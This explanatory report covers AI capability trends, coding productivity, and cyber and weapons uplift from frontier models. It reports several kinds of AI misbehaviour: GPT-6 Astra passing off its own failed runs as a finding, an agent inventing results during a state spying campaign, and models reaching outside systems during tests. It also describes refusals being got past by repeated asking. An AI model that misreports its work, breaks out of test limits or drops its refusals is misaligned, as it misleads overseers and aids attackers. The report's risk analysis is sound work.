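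Real work may also include jobs that nobody could do as described, an objection that Naam discusses. Even a few of these can greatly reduce an 80% horizon. If 15% of the jobs at every length are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all jobs. For the model with the 16-hour horizon above, this would cut the 80% horizon from 3.2 hours to 39 minutes, a factor of five. Impossible jobs could therefore account for part of Naam's gap, but are unlikely to account for all of it.

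### From a week to a month and a year

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until models can finish a longer task is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Going from a 40-hour week of work to a 167-hour month takes about 2.1 doublings, and going from a week to a 2,000-hour year takes about 5.6.

METR has published several doubling times, depending on the tasks and the period. For models from 2019 to 2025 it was 196 days. With the larger set of tasks, METR found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The dates below assume a 50% horizon of 40 hours in late November 2026:

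| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 131 days | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 196 days | December 2027 | November 2029 |

Even at the slowest rate, models would be able to finish month-long tasks by the end of 2027. METR's original 2025 paper gave a more cautious range of 2027 to 2031, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. These dates assume a 50% success rate on tidy software tasks. If the horizon for 80% success is a fifth as long, as in the example above, it would reach a month about eight months later at the November rate.

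The starting point could easily be wrong, but that would shift the dates by only months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, and found that the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would move the dates by about four months at the November rate and eight months at the slowest rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

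ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. This would understate the horizons of recent models relative to older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend. When METR moved to the bigger set in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models hadn't changed, but a forecaster using the old tasks would have expected slower progress than one using the new tasks.

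METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians, looked at how difficult the 228 tasks were for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. A model that goes from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily, as METR assumes. This is mildly reassuring for the forecasts, since they concern long tasks. But there are too few very long tasks to tell whether the pattern continues, and a project of 2,000 hours may be difficult in ways that one of 20 hours isn't.

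Small choices in the analysis also have larger effects at longer time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

Nobody knows whether the pace will hold. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) used a large share of the computing power that AI companies buy. Companies could expand it very quickly only while that share was small. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

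Progress could also speed up if models help build their successors. METR reported in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a much bolder forecast than any in the table, and one measurement at one company can't establish that the acceleration will compound.

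Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has found these forecasts hard. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Less than two months later, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that were longer than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least some of the time. Agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would have taken people weeks or months. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

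The work week that METR reported in November is around 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her revised guess from March. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed its tasks by then and the year wasn't over. Still, it looks as if Cotra was too cautious in January and overcorrected in March.

Naam's objection is harder to answer by fitting a better curve. If the tasks agents can finish in real work were always 33 times shorter than those in METR's tests, they would reach METR's current length after about five doublings, or a year and a half at the November rate. But Naam estimates that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If it keeps growing, agents could be finishing year-long software tasks on METR's scale in 2028 while companies still hesitate to give them a day of ordinary work unsupervised.

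## Does faster coding make whole projects faster?

Faster coding usually makes a project faster, but by much less than the coding itself speeds up, because the rest of the work may stay as slow as before even when a model writes code 60 times faster. The field studies of 2026 mostly support this. Developers with AI tools write far more code and propose about twice as many changes, but release only somewhat more software.

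### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. The same arithmetic applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

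Stripe's migration took a day instead of more than two months, a roughly sixtyfold gain counting weekends, so s is about 60. If a project lasts ten months and coding takes three of them, p is 0.3. Those three months shrink to about a day and a half, but the other seven remain, so the project goes only 1.4 times faster. If coding takes nine of the ten months, it shrinks to four or five days, and the project goes 8.7 times faster.

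| Coding's share of the project | Coding twice as fast | Coding 60 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 38 | 100 |

In the 30% case, a model that wrote code instantly would finish the project barely sooner than one that wrote it sixty times faster. Halving the other seven months as well would help much more, making the whole project 2.8 times faster.

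Coding's share of the work varies a lot between projects. Dubach (2026), an independent blogger, puts it at 25% to 35% of software development, a loose estimate but a plausible one for new products. In a migration, the share is probably much closer to 90%, since the old program already defines what the new one should do. This is one reason migrations show such large speedups, and why those speedups are a poor guide to other projects.

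### The parts that stay slow

If a thermostat maker wanted to add a feature that turns down the heating when nobody is home, a model could write the code in an afternoon.

The firm first has to decide what the feature should do. A motion sensor gives much the same reading when someone is asleep upstairs as when the house is empty, and customers may disagree about whether a cold bedroom is worse than a high bill. The model can produce five versions, but a person has to choose one. An engineer should then review the code because it controls a boiler.

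The firm also has to test the feature on real thermostats in real houses, preferably in cold weather, which may mean waiting for winter even if the code is ready early. Its lawyers have to approve the feature, since the device now records when people are out. Finally, a careful firm would send the update to 1% of its thermostats and wait a week or two for complaints before sending it to the rest.

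Amdahl's law assumes that these steps take as long as before, but AI can shorten some of them by reviewing code or simulating a house, and some can overlap with the coding. Faster coding can also lengthen them, because engineers who write twice as much code give their colleagues twice as much to review.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling engineering productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

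The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers weren't gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after that developer started using the tools with the change for coworkers whose use stayed the same that month, and found a gain of 1.46 times. The rest of the increase came for everyone at once in early 2026, perhaps because of better models or perhaps for some other reason, so AI's effect on the company could be anywhere between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two other statistical methods put the average gain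 at only 14% and 18%, and neither figure was significant at the 5% level. These are probably underestimates, because they count none of the early 2026 rise as an effect of AI.

Review became the bottleneck. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing:

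| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company therefore got around Amdahl's law partly by doing less of the slow step. This may not have hurt quality, since the share of changes that engineers later reverted (undid) did not rise. But reverts are a crude measure, because engineers fix many bugs without undoing the original change, and fewer people were reading the code closely enough to notice problems.

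The conditions were also unusually good. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its monthly bill for one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Even so, the gain in older projects was only 12%, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 44% in projects started since 2022. He and his colleagues treat their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an average for the industry.

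Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations and finds that reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. Fewer than 30% of pull requests from contributors the study calls "fleet operators" get a human review. AI can't fully explain this low rate, because the group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were common.

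### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains beyond pull requests toward finished products, using data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-users from the same week would have been less reliable, because many of those non-users were probably using AI privately.

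The gains shrink at almost every stage on the way to a release:

| Measure | Output with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These figures combine the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone. The 2.8-fold increase in commits is the often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity. The 17.3-fold increase in lines of code is a bad measure of productivity, since models tend to write long code and extra length doesn't make a program more useful.

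Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but in none did total usage of new apps rise, as measured by ratings or downloads in the apps' first three months. More of the new apps had hardly any users. Either the extra apps weren't very good or people need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

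To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, which is low. Suppose for illustration that both inputs count equally. The output Y of a stage is then

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

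where X is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort. If both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling X raises Y by 21%, and an unlimited supply of X raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law has the same form with each 3 replaced by a 1, and there an unlimited supply of X would double Y. If the estimate is right, human steps hold software back even more than Amdahl's law implies.

However, the 30% may understate what AI adds. The study counts a release with ten new features the same as a release with one small fix. It also leaves out software that firms write for their own use, which includes work like Stripe's migration. Still, releases are closer than commits to what users care about, and including the missing software is unlikely to raise the gain from 30% to anything near 180%.

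### How much time people save

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks and could use AI on a random half or so of them. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. People who expect AI to disappoint often cite this result, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. The trial's most useful lesson is that self-reports can be far off, since the developers overestimated AI's effect on their own time by about 40 percentage points.

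A follow-up trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. But the true gain was probably larger, because many developers now refuse to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. One developer left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand, and these would have shown a large gain.

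In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up meaningfully, and that this type of trial no longer measures the gain reliably. METR (2026) has since surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

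The difference makes sense, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days and truthfully report a huge gain in speed, although nobody would have spent two days on it. Even the lower figures could be too high, given what the first trial showed about self-reports. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group.

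*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can check only part of the argument because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

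By Amdahl's law, a company would double its overall speed if AI did half its work instantly and left the other half unchanged. That is a big effect for a whole research programme, though far less than a sixtyfold speedup. The effect could grow, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### Judging the work by its output

Another approach is to estimate how long engineers' work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI did this for the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate, from a summary and a sample of each pull request, how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate, spread it over the days on which the contributor had saved changes, and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors.

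In the second quarter of 2026, contributors did work that would have taken at least 24 hours unaided on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% represents only two days out of 101, but the share was even lower in the third and fourth quarters of 2025, which had far more data, so the increase is probably real.

Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The estimates are also rough. On the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. An engineer who worked for three days but recorded all the work on the third would also appear to have done it in one day. On 75% of the days in that last quarter, contributors produced less than 12 hours' worth of work, which a determined engineer could manage in a day without AI.

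Epoch's tests of AI models on its own work suggest why ordinary working days haven't changed more. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

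A score of 65% doesn't mean the model saves 65% of the time, because people still have to check its work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Somebody has to know the subject well enough to catch a mistake like that. If a model does a person's ten-hour task in ten minutes, but a person then needs four hours to find and fix the errors, the task gets done about 2.4 times as fast instead of 60 times as fast.

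AI saves much more time once its output is good enough to use without close checking. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees when Hong tested them in November. But models will probably become reliable at more tasks, which will leave people with less to check.

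### What this could mean for attackers

These studies cover companies, researchers and open-source programmers. None of them measured a criminal gang or a weapons programme, so any conclusions about security are inferences.

A small hostile group may have fewer slow steps than a company. A gang that writes ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, needs no approval from lawyers and has no customers to consult. It can test its program on the victims. If coding makes up 90% of the gang's work and 30% of a company's, the same sixtyfold gain in coding speed would make the gang 8.7 times faster overall and the company only 1.4 times faster. If so, productivity figures from companies badly understate how much a model speeds up attackers.

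But the group may have slow steps that companies don't. A gang has to get into networks without anyone noticing. A group that wants to build a weapon may need materials that are hard to buy discreetly, a place to test them and people with practical skill, and a failed test could expose the plan. If these steps take 70% of the time, the group's project speeds up 1.4 times, like the company's, rather than 8.7 times, like the gang's. The larger speedup seems more plausible for purely digital crime and the smaller one for physical weapons, though nobody has measured how much of the time the slow steps take in either case.

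Defenders also have a slow step, because a firm that writes a patch in an hour may wait weeks for its users to install it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model studied patches for the Firefox browser and built working attacks on versions whose users had not yet received them. Writing the patches faster would not have protected those users, who needed to receive them sooner.

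## Why does engineering skill also serve attackers and weapon builders?

Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as repairing the program or translating it into another programming language, so a model that gets better at engineering usually gets better at attacking software too. Engineering skill in a model helps builders of physical weapons much less, because they also need materials, workshops and test launches.

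### The shared skills

In the earlier example of the shop's invoices, an engineer and a thief did the same work to find a flaw. More generally, finding and exploiting flaws in a large program takes the same skills as understanding, changing and testing it. A model that gets better at general engineering should therefore also get better at attacking software. Few people would dispute that the skills overlap, but the conclusion could still be wrong if attackers mostly lack something other than coding skill.

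Looking for flaws also suits AI agents, as migrations do, because software can often check the result. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for unknown flaws in widely used programs, using a set-up much like that of the Bun rewrite. Each agent started from a different file, read the code, guessed what might go wrong and ran the program to find out. Another agent then reviewed the reports and dropped the trivial ones. An ordinary testing tool can show whether a suspected flaw in how a program handles memory is real. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

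When results are easy to check, a model can fail many times and still be useful. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash a machine over the internet. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

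People with little training in security can use this ability. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, and the next morning they had a complete, working exploit (a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw). They weren't typical beginners, since they had Anthropic's tools and computing power, but they lacked the expertise that used to be the main obstacle.

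### Did Mythos Preview learn to attack on purpose?

Anthropic reports that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for cyber attacks. Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's attack skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made it better at fixing flaws. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute also sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress, after finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached about the same level.

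Two companies reached this level within weeks of each other. That is decent evidence that the ability to attack systems comes from general engineering skill, since a special training recipe at one company would not have helped the other. But even a model that wasn't "explicitly" trained in security, if it learned to program from public code and text, almost certainly had a great deal about security flaws in its training data, whether or not anyone wanted it there.

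The ability to write exploits also arrived suddenly. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A month before, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. So the ability to attack doesn't always improve at the same rate as the ability to repair.

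The way success rates multiply across steps may explain much of the jump. Suppose an exploit needs ten steps and fails if any one of them does. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete the exploit in about 0.6% of attempts (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). If the success rate per step rises to 90%, it will succeed in about 35% of attempts. Making each step one and a half times as reliable makes the whole exploit almost 60 times as likely to work. These numbers are invented, but they show how a moderate gain in general skill can turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that often does. This suggests that a government that watches only for successful attacks may get very little warning.

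According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into pieces of an attack and then combine the pieces into a complete one. This was one of the main reasons for limiting the release to Project Glasswing.

### How closely do general and cyber skill move together?

A good test of the argument would compare many models' general scores with their cyber scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) comes fairly close. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and tracks it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index doesn't measure general ability, so it can't show whether Mythos Preview's general skill had jumped by a similar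 amount.

Growth rates allow a rougher comparison. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's doubling times for recent models on general software tasks are roughly three to four months, so general software ability may have been growing somewhat faster.

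This fits the argument but is only weak evidence for it. Any two things that double every few months will look related, METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, and the institute's estimate was still eight months in November 2025. General and cyber skill are very probably linked, but how closely is uncertain.

The link also seems to differ between finding flaws and exploiting them. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May, just after Project Glasswing began. Epoch AI points out that Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the rise may reflect more searching rather than a model that is better at finding flaws.

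The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for moving data over the internet, had reportedly scanned it with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard case, but the result supports Epoch AI's conclusion that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them. Mythos Preview is also better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves a lot of time for the people who fix them.

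### Breaking into a whole network

An intruder usually has to get through many machines to reach anything valuable, and a single flaw rarely opens them all. The AI Security Institute tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Models went from first completing the institute's easier range to reliably completing its hardest one in about eight months:

| Results published | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
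|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

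The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the May results.

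Zero Energy is a much harder test. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no deliberate weak path for models to find.

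The institute expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. It succeeded in all twelve runs, which doesn't prove that it always would, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time.

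The models did this by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen any of these behaviours on its ranges before. Engineers debug unfamiliar systems in much the same way, and this similarity is probably the clearest evidence that general engineering skill carries over to attack.

The conditions favoured the models, though. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, and there were again no active defenders.

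The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these conditions. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a security team plenty of time to notice an intruder and shut it out. The NCSC found in March that AI attackers tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, although those were much weaker models. But many small companies have nobody watching their network at night, so a test without defenders is quite realistic for them.

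Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular describes challenges it built from real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". A model that takes over a whole simulated network can therefore still fail against the hardest individual targets.

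OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a goal. The AI Security Institute believes its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach that level. Because Zero Energy is a single simulated network, it is better evidence of the ability to run a whole attack than of the ability to exploit many real systems.

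Models have also got into real systems by accident. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during security tests (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details. A model therefore doesn't need its most advanced skills to do damage outside a laboratory, since many real systems are easier to enter than Zero Energy.

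### What attackers have done with it

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first known case of a largely autonomous spying campaign (summarised in Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). A group that Anthropic attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state misled Claude about the purpose of the work and used it as an agent against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding ways into their systems and sorting stolen data, and human operators stepped in only at a few decision points.

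A few of the intrusions succeeded. The group used mostly ordinary, freely available tools, so the new part was how much of the work one agent could coordinate. The agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check them by hand.

By Amdahl's law, having an agent do 80% to 90% of the work would have made the campaign five to ten times faster, if the agent's share of the work was also its share of the time and the agent took no time at all. Checking for invented results would have reduced that gain. Even so, a fivefold gain would let the same number of spies go after five times as many targets. The campaign took place more than a year ago with a far weaker model than those now available, so it is better evidence that a state found agents worth using than of what agents can do today.

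The feared wave of attacks did not come for most of 2026. By September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, was still warning that attacks would rise. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his explanation that AI had made it possible to find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale, and had not created new ways to attack.

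Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found the attacks involved no new weaknesses and the tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency attributed this largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

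So the harm visible so far comes mainly from doing ordinary things more often. Woodward and Rogoyski made a similar argument in August, saying that AI makes existing gaps easier to exploit but doesn't yet create a way into well-kept systems. Zero Energy has since weakened the second half of that claim by showing that a network can follow much of the standard advice and still be breached, at least when nobody is monitoring it.

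Defenders have the same models, and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more from them than attackers in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but today they are a standard part of keeping software safe. The NCSC's Dave Chismon is more pessimistic about the near term, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

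Chismon's point seems right for now. A hospital that lets an agent change its live systems risks shutting down a ward if the agent makes a mistake, while a gang that uses an agent to attack the hospital risks very little. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers may have the advantage for a while. Fixing flaws also takes time. When Anthropic published its results in April, maintainers had fully patched less than 1% of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

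### Rockets and viruses

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude Code, its coding agent, in place of human software engineers on three weapons programmes. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the main findings in *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026). The programmes were for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another missile in several variants, one of them hypersonic. Claude helped write the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight.

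The group organised the work much as a software firm would. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

The group got as far as test-firing a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. A launch can fail because of the rocket's software, motor or body, so the failure is weak evidence about how good Claude's code was.

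The uplift is also hard to judge. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, objected that university students build similar flight computers and that much of the necessary software is already public. His objection is fair for a simple rocket but weaker for a long-range missile. Measuring the uplift properly would require comparing this group with a similar one that had no model, and there isn't one to study. The case does show that a group building weapons judged a coding agent useful enough to keep using it despite repeated refusals.

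Whatever Claude contributed to the software, it couldn't build the next rocket. Suppose a group needs 60 days to build each test rocket and 14 days to work out why the last one failed. Five rounds take 370 days. If a model cuts the analysis to one day, five rounds take 305 days, so the programme is only 1.2 times as fast. A flight simulation gives an agent quicker feedback, but it is only as accurate as its assumptions about the real rocket.

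Besides materials and secrecy, a weapons programme depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down, such as how far to tighten a bolt in thin metal before it strips. A model that has learned mostly from text will probably help less with this than with software, although it can suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed part.

Biology has a similar divide between design and physical work. Gene therapy often uses modified viruses to carry working genes into a patient's cells, and Anthropic's launch tests of Fable 5 included designing viruses for this purpose. This skill could help treat inherited diseases, and some of the same knowledge might help someone make a virus more harmful. But somebody still has to make the designed virus in a laboratory, keep it stable and find out whether it behaves as predicted, and tests in living cells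 take much longer than compiling code.

These physical obstacles protect best against people starting from nothing. A lone beginner with an excellent design still has no laboratory or rocket motor. A state or state-backed militia may already have the workshops and materials but be short of good programmers, and a coding agent would fill that gap. The same model can therefore help such a group much more than it helps a beginner, and a test on beginners could easily miss the larger effect.

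## How fast does a frontier capability spread?

Anyone who can pay can usually use a new frontier capability on launch day, with safeguards in place. In 2026, models that people can download and run without those safeguards have reached a similar level about four to seven months later. The price of achieving a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The ability to run the best models on a huge scale spreads more slowly because few organisations have the chips it requires.

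### How an ability gets around

The quickest way to get a capability is to rent access to a hosted model. The model runs on its developer's computers, so a customer needs only an account, a way to pay and an internet connection. The developer can turn customers away, monitor their requests and close their accounts, and a government can order it to stop offering the model. Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. But customers keep whatever they have already made, so an exploit the model wrote for them still works after their account is closed.

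Publishing a model's weights gives up all of these controls for good. Developers of open-weight models can still train them to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo this training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simply asked again a few times until it complied, as the institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

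Hardware requirements slow this channel. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good home graphics card holds. Most users will therefore rent machines to run it or pay a hosting firm. Smaller models later bring the same abilities to ordinary computers. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

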